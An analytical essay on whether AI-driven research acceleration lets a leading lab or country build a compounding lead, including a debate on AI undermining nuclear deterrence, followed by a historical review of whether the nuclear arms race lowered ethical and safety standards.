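By mid-2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing 80 per cent of the company's code. The share had been below 5 per cent before Anthropic previewed its coding agent in early 2025, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) gather other figures from the developers in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an Anthropic comparison, its models released in 2025 made better research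 decisions than human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on such agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

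Most of these figures measure how much the developers use AI, which is easier to count than how much faster they make progress. Some of the extra code may be code nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times. An influential 2025 experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive.

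AI did worse when METR tested it directly on research. Programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster. METR had six AI models try to improve on the record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000. They made only small contributions, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that human work on this problem costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. At that rate, people could have achieved a gain of about 4 per cent with $10,000.

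*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples in an orchard. The robot saves the owner a lot of work at first, but a person still has to pick the apples on the high branches. The developers' figures and METR's test could both be right if AI is now doing most of the easy work.

### How strong the feedback has to be

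AI can speed up research without setting off an acceleration that continues on its own. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. On this index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-4 (2023) scores about 126 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

The calculation starts from the fact that improvements get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that if developers triple the efficiency of their algorithms, they must also triple their research effort to keep progress going at the same rate. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. If each point makes research about 15 per cent more productive, seven points come close to supplying the extra effort without any more people or chips. Anything above that, and progress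 speeds up by itself. In symbols, the condition is

r × e × c > 1

where r is the return to research (about 1), c is the response of capabilities to better algorithms (about 6.5), and e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point. The condition holds when e is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI gave researchers no benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, tripling efficiency less than doubles research effort, but progress needs three times as much. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make researchers about nine times as productive.

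The figures of 9 and 15 per cent are both uncertain. If the true gain in productivity was twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey, the gain per point would be only about 4 per cent, not 9. The threshold of 15 per cent assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold. That would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent per point would already make the feedback strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, and two of them wrote in a research note for METR (2026) that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

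An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same. If AI makes one a thousand times cheaper but cannot improve the other, the total cost falls only by about half. Computing power may be the part that AI cannot improve quickly. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power on experiments rather than final training runs, so ten times as many ideas might only mean a longer wait for chips to test them. AI may also improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A developer could then pull far ahead in writing algorithms but gain much less in designing weapons or running an economy.

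### Leads between companies and leads between countries

If AI research speeds up for everyone, a follower could stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows. For example, if a rival is always six months behind and capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. If capability comes to double every three months, the same six months makes the leader four times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. This is the best version of the claim that a small lead widens, because it doesn't require the leader to be better at research than its rivals. But it does require progress to keep accelerating, and it gives the leader only six months to use the advantage.

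Leads between AI companies have been short so far. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year, and no model since has stayed there for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

Those are the times that individual models spent at the top, though, and a company can replace its own top model. Among the released models that Epoch AI scores, OpenAI had the highest-scoring one from mid-December 2025 until at least the end of June 2026, with four different models. But in June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of OpenAI's best score, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. If OpenAI's lead had been compounding, its margin should have grown.

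The American lead over China has been longer and steadier. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That comparison ends in December 2025, but it can be updated with later scores from the same index.

| Date | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
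| End of July 2025 | 147.1 (o3 and Grok 4) | 145.0 (Qwen3) | 2 |
| Mid-December 2025 | 154.7 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 146.6 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 8 |
| End of June 2026 | 161.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 153.2 (Qwen3.7-Max) | 8 |

The gap widened in the second half of 2025 and then stayed the same while American developers were using far more AI in their research. The widening may be partly noise, since the uncertainty range for each score spans roughly ten points. Qwen3.7-Max reached about the same level in May 2026 as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had in November 2025, a lag of six months. The lead doesn't appear to be compounding or disappearing.

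Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, limit the value of a lead over everybody else. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, scored within a point of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released seven months earlier. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Someone who wants last year's AI capability can often download it, while the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors after it learned how the American bomb worked.

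### A race without a finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for Lawfare, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that knowledge about AI leaks so readily that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. They would therefore expect short lags. OpenAI said little about how its first reasoning model, o1, worked when it released the model in September 2024. But the release showed competitors that the approach was viable, and DeepSeek had its own version, R1, four months later. Hiroshima similarly showed Stalin that an atomic bomb was possible, but the Soviet Union then needed four years to build one.

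Rivals can also train their models on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation. Anthropic says DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Spies could also steal the models themselves, because private companies store them in networked data centres, which are easier targets than classified government facilities.

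Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads last for decades. Their examples are stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the leader's advantage comes from factories, capital and manufacturing skills that nobody can learn from a paper. Such advantages probably help explain why American AI companies have shorter leads over each other than the United States has over China. American companies can buy the same chips and hire one another's researchers, while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. If so, the American lead over China depends more on hardware than on AI that improves itself.

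Like Horowitz and Kahn, they conclude that the race has no finish line, because a country that builds the best AI model still has to build the next one. They think a country could win permanently only by stopping its rival from ever catching up, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Anyone who talks about winning for good should then say which of these they mean. An economic victory would be weaker still, because users can easily switch between AI models and care about price and reliability as well as intelligence.

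The recent record supports Arbel and Tokson, but all of it comes from years when the leaders sold their best models soon after building them. A company that used its best model only for its own research would give rivals no outputs to copy and no proof that a new method worked, and outsiders wouldn't see how far ahead it was. Arbel and Tokson also say that rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves, unless the returns to self-improvement were exponential. In the example of the six-month lag, even steady exponential growth doesn't widen the gap, which supports them. But if the growth rate itself rises, a leader that means to disarm a rival could do so before the rival catches up.

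### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear rival

Sam Winter-Levy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that even a country with a very large lead in AI cannot simply dominate a nuclear-armed rival while nuclear deterrence holds, but that it could if AI undermines deterrence.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks that deterrence will hold. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, he argues that to undermine deterrence, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against those that survived. He considers both unlikely, however intelligent the AI is, because thousands of steps would have to go right the first time in an operation that nobody could rehearse. A defender can also add decoys or choose positions at random.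 An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 separate targets has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 per cent per target, there is almost a one in ten chance that at least one survives.

Fearon uses North Korea to show the limits of economic power. It has 7 per cent of the American population and a minuscule economy, yet the United States can neither invade it safely nor make it give up its nuclear weapons. AI that made America several times richer would not change that. But he thinks the first country to exploit AI could gain on the battlefield where nuclear threats are less credible, such as in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. A lead could therefore be valuable in such conflicts without being decisive.

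Govind Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, disagrees. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) argues that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of military equipment tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead could then afford several enormous projects at once that its rival could not afford to counter. The table shows what the attacker would have to achieve and how, according to Fearon, the defender might respond.

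| Nuclear forces | What AI would have to make possible (Pimpale) | What the defender could do (Fearon) |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Find every one with radar and laser satellites, follow each with underwater drones, and destroy them all within minutes | Use decoys, or move submarines to large inland lakes |
| Mobile missiles | Track every launcher by radar satellite until the moment of attack | Use decoys and hide the launchers |
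| Warning and command systems | Confuse or delay the warning, or strike within about ten minutes from submarines close by | Cut the systems off from outside networks and keep codes on paper |
| Missiles that survive | Shoot them down with tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit | Deliver bombs by torpedo, or hide them in the attacker's country beforehand |

Parts of this are more plausible than they sound. Radar satellites can detect the wakes of moving submarines under certain conditions, and lasers can find even stationary submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. Pimpale's case also fits Lieber and Press's warning that hidden forces may not stay hidden. But spotting a submarine occasionally is much easier than tracking all of them at once, so his case depends heavily on the underwater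 drones.

His cost argument has a bigger problem. He imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million, which makes defence uneconomic, and then supposes that AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would only bring the interceptor down to the cost of the missile.

Even a tenfold fall in costs is hard to derive from Pimpale's evidence. At the two American launch companies whose accounts he cites, research and administration make up 49 to 69 per cent of spending, and production and launches make up the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to cut production and launch costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale replies that much of the production cost is for engineers'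 time. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Engineers' time may account for much of the cost of some components, but his article doesn't show that it does for whole missile defences.

The attacker would also need its lead to last. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, Pimpale estimates that the attacker would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. China's lag is about seven months. If that continued, China would have AI as good as the attacker's first system within the first year and could use it to design decoys and cheaper missiles while the attacker was still launching its satellites. The attacker therefore needs a lead that compounds, as does the sole winner in the Lowy Institute's argument. Fearon's case is stronger because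 it holds whether or not the lead compounds. Even if a lead lasted for years, its holder would still have to risk its own cities on a strike it could never test.

### The danger of not knowing

A government may act rashly if it merely believes it is losing its deterrent. Pimpale expects that countries which feared losing their ability to retaliate would build more weapons, shorten the time for decisions and prepare to launch on warning alone, long before a rival finished its satellites. Some might sabotage the rival's AI projects. Karl Mueller similarly argues in the RAND collection that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than how close anyone really is.

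In another chapter of that collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps concludes that the years before advanced AI arrives are more dangerous than its arrival. Unlike missiles, which inspectors can count, progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters, so governments will assume the worst about each other. She thinks rapid development could shorten this period, provided rivals can follow each other's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She suggests that once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate crises and see how an adversary might interpret a move before they make it.

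The missile gap supports Kreps's argument that uncertainty is dangerous but not her argument for speed, because better intelligence was enough to end it without a new weapon. Most of the benefit of her proposal would come from openness, and a slower race could be open too. She acknowledges that a country that discloses its progress may fall behind one that does not. She expects AGI in 15 to 30 years, so even a faster race would leave governments guessing for years, and they would need ways to check on each other in the meantime.

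Governments already know more about released commercial models than Eisenhower knew about Soviet missiles, because anyone can look up how a Chinese or American one scores. The uncertainty is about companies' unreleased models and what armed forces are doing with the models they have.

### What would show whether leads compound

Several things that outsiders can observe, or that developers could publish, would distinguish a lead that compounds from one that rivals keep erasing.

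| Observation | If leads compound | If leads vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity gained per index point | Rises above about 15 per cent and stays there | Stays below, or rises briefly and falls back |
| The top company's margin | Grows with each new model | Rivals match it within months |
| China's lag behind the best American model | Grows beyond the previous maximum of 14 months | Shrinks below the previous minimum of four months |
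| Lag of open-weight models | Grows well beyond a year | Shrinks to a few months |

A constant lag is harder to interpret because its significance depends on how fast frontier AI is improving. A seven-month lead would be worth little if AI were improving slowly, but a great deal if capability were doubling every month.

The first row is the most informative but has the worst data. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. There are no public figures for the agents' share of spending. Developers could also run controlled trials, which would give much better evidence than asking engineers how productive they feel. A developer would give some research teams the newest model and others the previous one, then measure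 how much more the first group achieved.

The signs to watch for are a navy that can follow a rival's submarines continuously for weeks and an interceptor that costs less than the missile it is meant to stop. Either would suggest that a lead in AI could have military value against a nuclear power, which benchmark scores cannot show.

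## Whether nuclear rivals lowered their ethical and safety standards to keep up

A country that fears a rival's lead may lower its ethical and safety standards to catch up. CNAS expects closely matched powers to do this in AI, most of all in genetics, where it thinks new capabilities without coordination "lend themselves to a race to the bottom in ethical standards". A common view is that the nuclear superpowers, by contrast, built up their weapons without pushing each other to lower their standards.

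Four questions help to test that view case by case:

1. Was there a standard that people at the time recognised?
2. Did the government lower it, or refuse to adopt it?
3. Was a rival the reason?
4. Did the rival answer in kind?

A case is a race to the bottom on norms only if the answer to all four questions is yes. If the rival never responds, one country has let its standards slip under pressure, which may hurt a great many people but does not lead to further rounds of lowering standards.

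### Dropping the bomb on a city

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and some of the Manhattan Project's scientists in Chicago were asking what the bomb was now for. A committee of seven, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilárd, wrote to the secretary of war's advisers. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb. The committee thought other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union did so in four.

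Franck's committee proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then say that it had such a weapon and had not used it. The committee cited poison gas as a precedent. The United States had large stocks of gas but had not used them, and polls showed that Americans would disapprove of using gas even to shorten the war with Japan. The committee admitted that this revulsion was partly irrational, since gas is no more inhuman than bombs and bullets, but thought the public might feel the same way about atomic bombs once it understood them.

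The Franck Report of June 1945 also had an argument for readers who thought international control was hopeless. If a race was coming anyway, America should delay it and build up its stockpile while other countries were still unsure whether a bomb would work. That month, four leading physicists, including Oppenheimer, considered a demonstration and reported that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

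In September 1939 Roosevelt appealed to the warring countries not to bomb civilians, but their air forces abandoned that standard well before Hiroshima. In March 1945 more than 300 American bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed over 100,000 people, according to a paper in the Federation of American Scientists report. The United States was not responding to a nuclear rival, because Germany was beaten and Japan was nowhere near a bomb. Some historians think Truman's advisers also wanted the atomic bombings to impress Moscow, but a show of strength is different from lowering a standard for fear that a rival will do it first, and Stalin had no bomb at the time.

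The decision to build the bomb is closer to a race to the bottom. Franck and his colleagues explained that scientists had hurried to build it because they feared Germany would make one "without any moral constraints regarding its use", though they were now reluctant to see it used. People reason this way in a race to the bottom, but Germany was hardly racing to build a bomb.

### The hydrogen bomb

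Four years later the United States, now facing a nuclear rival, had to decide whether to build a far bigger weapon. After the Soviet test of August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) met under Oppenheimer at the end of October, and none favoured such an effort.

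They objected to the hydrogen bomb, not to nuclear weapons in general. In the same report they asked for more bomb material, more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and work on "boosting" atomic bombs with a little fusion fuel. They thought an imaginative effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but they were troubled that its power had no upper limit. Fusion fuel is cheap and designers can keep adding it, so only the means of delivery limits the size of the explosion, and a ship can carry much more than an aircraft. They expected a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. They wrote that using it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

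The committee disagreed about what America should promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if Moscow used one, America could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also argued that by holding back, America could set an example and put some limit on total war.

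The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger language, calling the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied American restraint to an invitation for other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They wanted the president to make this offer and to say that developing the weapon was wrong. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because no country could be sure the bomb worked without testing it, and other countries would very probably detect work that had reached the point of a test. Their proposal addressed the fear that a rival will gain by secretly cheating, which drives a race to the bottom.

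Lilienthal (1949) reported in *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission to President Truman* that the five commissioners also disagreed. David Lilienthal, Henry Smyth and one other commissioner opposed the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and build the bomb if that failed. All five accepted that Super programmes on both sides would intensify the arms race, and that perhaps ten of the bombs might pollute the atmosphere dangerously. Smyth pointed out that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. Dean answered that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly.

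The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and said that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. They wrote that these and other military considerations "decisively outweigh the possible social, psychological and moral objections".

Some supporters of the hydrogen bomb also questioned whether there was an ethical standard that required refusing it. In January 1950, Hickerson complained in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for United Nations Affairs* that a draft policy paper treated atomic bombs as ethically different from weapons that kill on a smaller scale. In a letter in US State Department records, a supporter accused the opponents of "horror-inspired logic" because they called the hydrogen bomb uniquely terrible and also said it had little military value. But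 a weapon can be both if it destroys far more than any war aim requires.

Truman appointed Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him. On January 31, 1950, according to Time's *The H-Bomb Delay*, they tensely discussed whether the spy Klaus Fuchs, who had just confessed, had given the Soviets a head start. Only Lilienthal voted against going ahead. Their meeting with Truman took seven minutes, and he had already decided, according to a history on the Oxford University Press blog. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he told the public that the commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

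Soviet physicists had been studying the hydrogen bomb since the 1940s, with some help from Fuchs, and their government ordered full development less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, neither government held back. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness. If so, each side rejected the standard because it correctly expected the other to do the same. The answer to all four questions is yes, although the standard was only ever a proposal.

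### What waiting would have cost

Even if Truman was right about Stalin, he could still have been wrong to hurry. The physicist Herbert York had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, which the government set up in 1952 with Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's leading advocate. In his 1975 article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York asked what would have happened if America had followed its advisers and the Soviet Union had gone ahead anyway.

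| | First American hydrogen bomb of unlimited power | First Soviet one |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | Late 1955 or early 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | Late 1955 or early 1956 | November 1955 |

In both alternatives, the Soviet test of August 1953 warns the Americans. That bomb could not be scaled up indefinitely. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) write in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that it released almost half a megaton. The United States had tested an ordinary atomic bomb of 500 kilotons in November 1952. York thought that an American crash programme starting in 1953 would have taken no longer than the real one, and probably less time, because it would have had better computers, results from boosting tests and broader political support. A gap of a few months either way would hardly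 have mattered, since a country typically needs several years to get from a first test to an arsenal.

York thought a longer Soviet delay was more likely, because the American test of 1952 had shown Soviet scientists that there was a much better design to look for. He added that fallout from the test may have given them clues. Russian participants later said they had learned nothing useful from the fallout, which weakens this part of his case and makes his worst alternative somewhat more likely. Even that alternative leaves the two countries about level, with the United States far ahead in atomic bombs.

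York had the advantage of hindsight, but his main point did not depend on it, because the General Advisory Committee had said in 1949 that atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. The Joint Chiefs did not answer that point in their memorandum that November, although they commented on the committee's military views the following January. A better objection is that York considered only the military consequences. If the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb first, the American public might have reacted with alarm, as it did to the first Soviet satellite in 1957, and demanded a rushed response. York put the chance that restraint would have prevented hydrogen bombs altogether well below even, but he thought it worth taking because the risk was small.

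Teller believed that scruples had delayed the hydrogen bomb. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him as saying that moral support from men like Oppenheimer after Hiroshima would have saved the country four years. This seems doubtful, because the design Teller had pursued in the 1940s did not work, and he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that did only in 1951. Galison and Bernstein describe how scientists kept arguing about the bomb after Truman's announcement. Hans Bethe publicly opposed it in February 1950 and later worked on it, partly in the hope of proving it impossible.

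### Fallout

Nuclear tests endangered people who lived nearby, and officials knew it. In 1946, before testing two atomic bombs at Bikini in the Marshall Islands, the US Navy moved people off Rongelap and other atolls as a precaution. On March 1, 1954, the Americans tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in a test called Castle Bravo, but did not move the people of Rongelap. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons. York gives the actual yield as 15 megatons. A form of lithium that the designers had thought almost inert added to the explosion. In the hours before the test, forecasters had warned of less favourable winds, but the commanders went ahead.

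Radioactive ash fell on Rongelap that day, and the Navy took two days to evacuate the island. The fallout reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The boat's radio operator died that September. Most of the Rongelap children under ten at the time later developed thyroid disease.

Rivalry made the Bravo test urgent. Less than three months after it, the General Advisory Committee (1954) reiterated that testing was one of the most important elements of the American weapons programme. But an evacuation beforehand would have delayed Bravo by days at most, so miscalculation and indifference explain the harm better than Soviet competition does. The Soviet Union did not respond by taking less care of its own villagers, and it had recently learned some caution from the United States. In the summer of 1953, Sakharov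 and his colleagues used an American manual to estimate the fallout from their coming test, and the army hurriedly moved thousands of people out of the fallout's path.

The return to testing in 1961 was a race to the bottom. From November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all paused testing while they negotiated a ban. No treaty bound them, and Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that America was free to resume, but the pause held for almost three years. The Soviet Union ended it on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. It set off more than fifty explosions in little over two months, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks and atmospheric testing the next April. There were more nuclear tests in 1962 than in any other year. The race lasted about two years, until the two governments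 agreed to the partial test ban of 1963.

Competition inside a country could have the same effect. Sakharov had asked Khrushchev not to resume testing, and Khrushchev told him in front of his colleagues to leave politics to the politicians. In 1962 Sakharov tried to stop a test that largely duplicated one by another Soviet laboratory. He had calculated that fallout from each large explosion would eventually kill thousands of people. No American threat required both tests, but he failed because the two laboratories, which were under the same ministry, each wanted their own.

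### Experiments, releases and waste

The US government sponsored about 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974, according to a 1995 report by an advisory committee that President Clinton had appointed. Many used small doses of radioactive tracers and probably did no physical harm. In one of the more serious cases, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947 to learn how the body retains it. The committee found that, with at most one exception, the patients had not consented.

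The US government had a standard for human experiments by 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission's general manager wrote that experimenters needed a patient's informed consent. In 1953 the secretary of defence adopted the Nuremberg Code, the rules American judges had set when they convicted Nazi doctors, but he classified his order top secret, so many researchers never learned of it.

Doctors gave the plutonium injections because officials in the bomb programme wanted to know how much plutonium its workers could safely absorb. But nobody argued that the Soviets would gain an advantage if American doctors asked permission. Another document from 1947 gives a more ordinary reason for secrecy, telling officials to withhold papers on human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Doctors outside the weapons programme also experimented on patients without asking them in those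 years, so much of the fault lay with the medical profession.

The Green Run had much more to do with the Soviet Union. In December 1949, three months after Americans detected the first Soviet test, operators at the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine, compared with around 15 from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Hanford normally let used reactor fuel cool for about three months before dissolving it, so that most of the iodine decayed. For the Green Run, the operators waited only 16 days and bypassed the filters. They apparently wanted to practise detecting Soviet plants, which they assumed were working in similar haste, so they lowered their own standards to imitate them. People living downwind did not find out until 1986, and the Soviet government did not know about the release, so it can't have responded to it.

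Hanford released nearly 700,000 curies of iodine between 1944 and 1947, during and just after the rush to make the first bombs. This was far more than the Green Run released. Longer cooling and better filters then reduced the emissions while the United States had no nuclear rival.

The Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak, in the Urals, began operating in 1948 under orders from Beria to end the American monopoly. The annual limit on workers' radiation doses was about 30 rem, but in 1951 the average worker in the plutonium extraction plant received more than 100, about twenty times the current American limit for nuclear workers. Between 1949 and 1956, Mayak poured about 2.75 million curies of waste into the Techa river, which villagers drank from. In September 1957, a waste tank exploded after its cooling failed, contaminating thousands of square miles. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people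 over the next two years and did not admit the accident until 1989.

The historian Kate Brown compares the Hanford and Mayak plants in *Plutopia* (2013) and estimates that each released at least 200 million curies over four decades, mostly during routine operation. Both governments lowered their standards for the sake of the race, but not because they had seen each other do so. Mayak was at its worst while Hanford was improving.

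### Keeping weapons ready and keeping them safe

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it to and never otherwise. These aims conflict, because each extra safety device might fail in war and stop the weapon from working. In the late 1950s, when Americans feared that the Soviet Union was getting ahead in missiles, the Air Force began keeping some bombers in the air, armed with hydrogen bombs, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground.

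On January 24, 1961, one of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs of nearly 4 megatons each. Three of the eight crew died. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of the steps that normally precede an explosion. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at a weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Other engineers have questioned how close the bomb came to exploding, but its designers had not intended its safety to depend on one switch.

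In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined such incidents to see which of two theories fitted the American nuclear forces. According to the first, well-run organisations can operate dangerous technology almost without accidents by training hard and building in backups. According to the second, small failures in complicated systems combine in ways nobody foresees, and backups create new ways to fail. Sagan expected the safety record to support the first theory but found more evidence for the second.

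Several of Sagan's cases come from the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at an air base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. In Montana, according to Sagan, officers hurrying to get the first Minuteman missiles ready rigged the equipment in a way that could have allowed a launch without the usual safeguards. He also found that commanders often hid or explained away such failures, which made them harder to learn from.

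The Soviet Union also cut corners on safety when it was behind. In October 1960 Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of its missile forces, was so impatient to test a new intercontinental missile that he let technicians repair it on the launch pad with its fuel tanks full. It caught fire and killed Nedelin and about a hundred others. He was rushing partly to meet a holiday deadline, but also to build the force that Khrushchev had been boasting about.

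Here the first three answers are yes for both countries, and the fourth is mostly no. Soviet leaders did not keep armed bombers constantly in the air, and for years they stored many warheads away from the missiles under separate guard, because they worried about losing control of them. The Americans stopped their airborne alert in 1968, after another bomber crashed in Greenland. By then they had missiles in silos and submarines that could survive an attack, so they needed the airborne bombers much less. Also in 1968, the Pentagon required that new weapons have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident, but older weapons that fell short of this stayed in service for decades.

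### Standards that rose

The norm against using nuclear weapons grew stronger during the arms race. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald asks why the United States did not use them after 1945, even against enemies that could not retaliate in kind. Fear of nuclear retaliation only partly explains US restraint in Vietnam, and it poorly explains restraint in Iraq in 1991. She argues that leaders came to see first use as something a civilised country does not do, and that even those who disagreed expected it to cause them serious political damage.

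Her best evidence is that powerful people tried to destroy the norm and failed. In 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they had to get rid of the taboo, because they wanted atomic weapons as a cheap answer to large communist armies. That October the administration adopted a policy of treating them "as available for use" as other munitions. It was trying to lower a standard because of a rival. But the Soviet Union, weaker in nuclear weapons, had more to gain from condemning them. It had backed the Stockholm Appeal of 1950, a petition to ban the bomb for which the organisers claimed hundreds of millions of signatures. Allied governments and protesters at home also objected to using nuclear weapons, and CNAS notes that the protest movements became a force American leaders had to contend with.

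The Soviet campaign was cynical, since Moscow was building its own bombs as fast as it could, but the campaign still helped the norm. Rivals competing for other countries' good opinion can raise a standard.

Tannenwald's critics doubt that the taboo is very strong. In a survey experiment published in 2013, Daryl Press, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether they preferred a nuclear or a conventional strike to destroy a terrorist weapons laboratory. Only about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. The survey suggests that a leader who broke the taboo might find plenty of public support, though it does not refute Tannenwald's account, which rests mainly on what officials thought.

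Control over the weapons also improved. The *1952 FRUS Staff Study* (1952) quotes Truman's statement of November 1950 that by law only the president could authorise their use. For years, only obedience enforced this rule. In 1960 members of Congress visited bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft guarded by a single young sentry. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks, known as permissive action links, for the American weapons in Europe. The Soviet Union developed its own devices, so in this case a rival's response raised safety standards.

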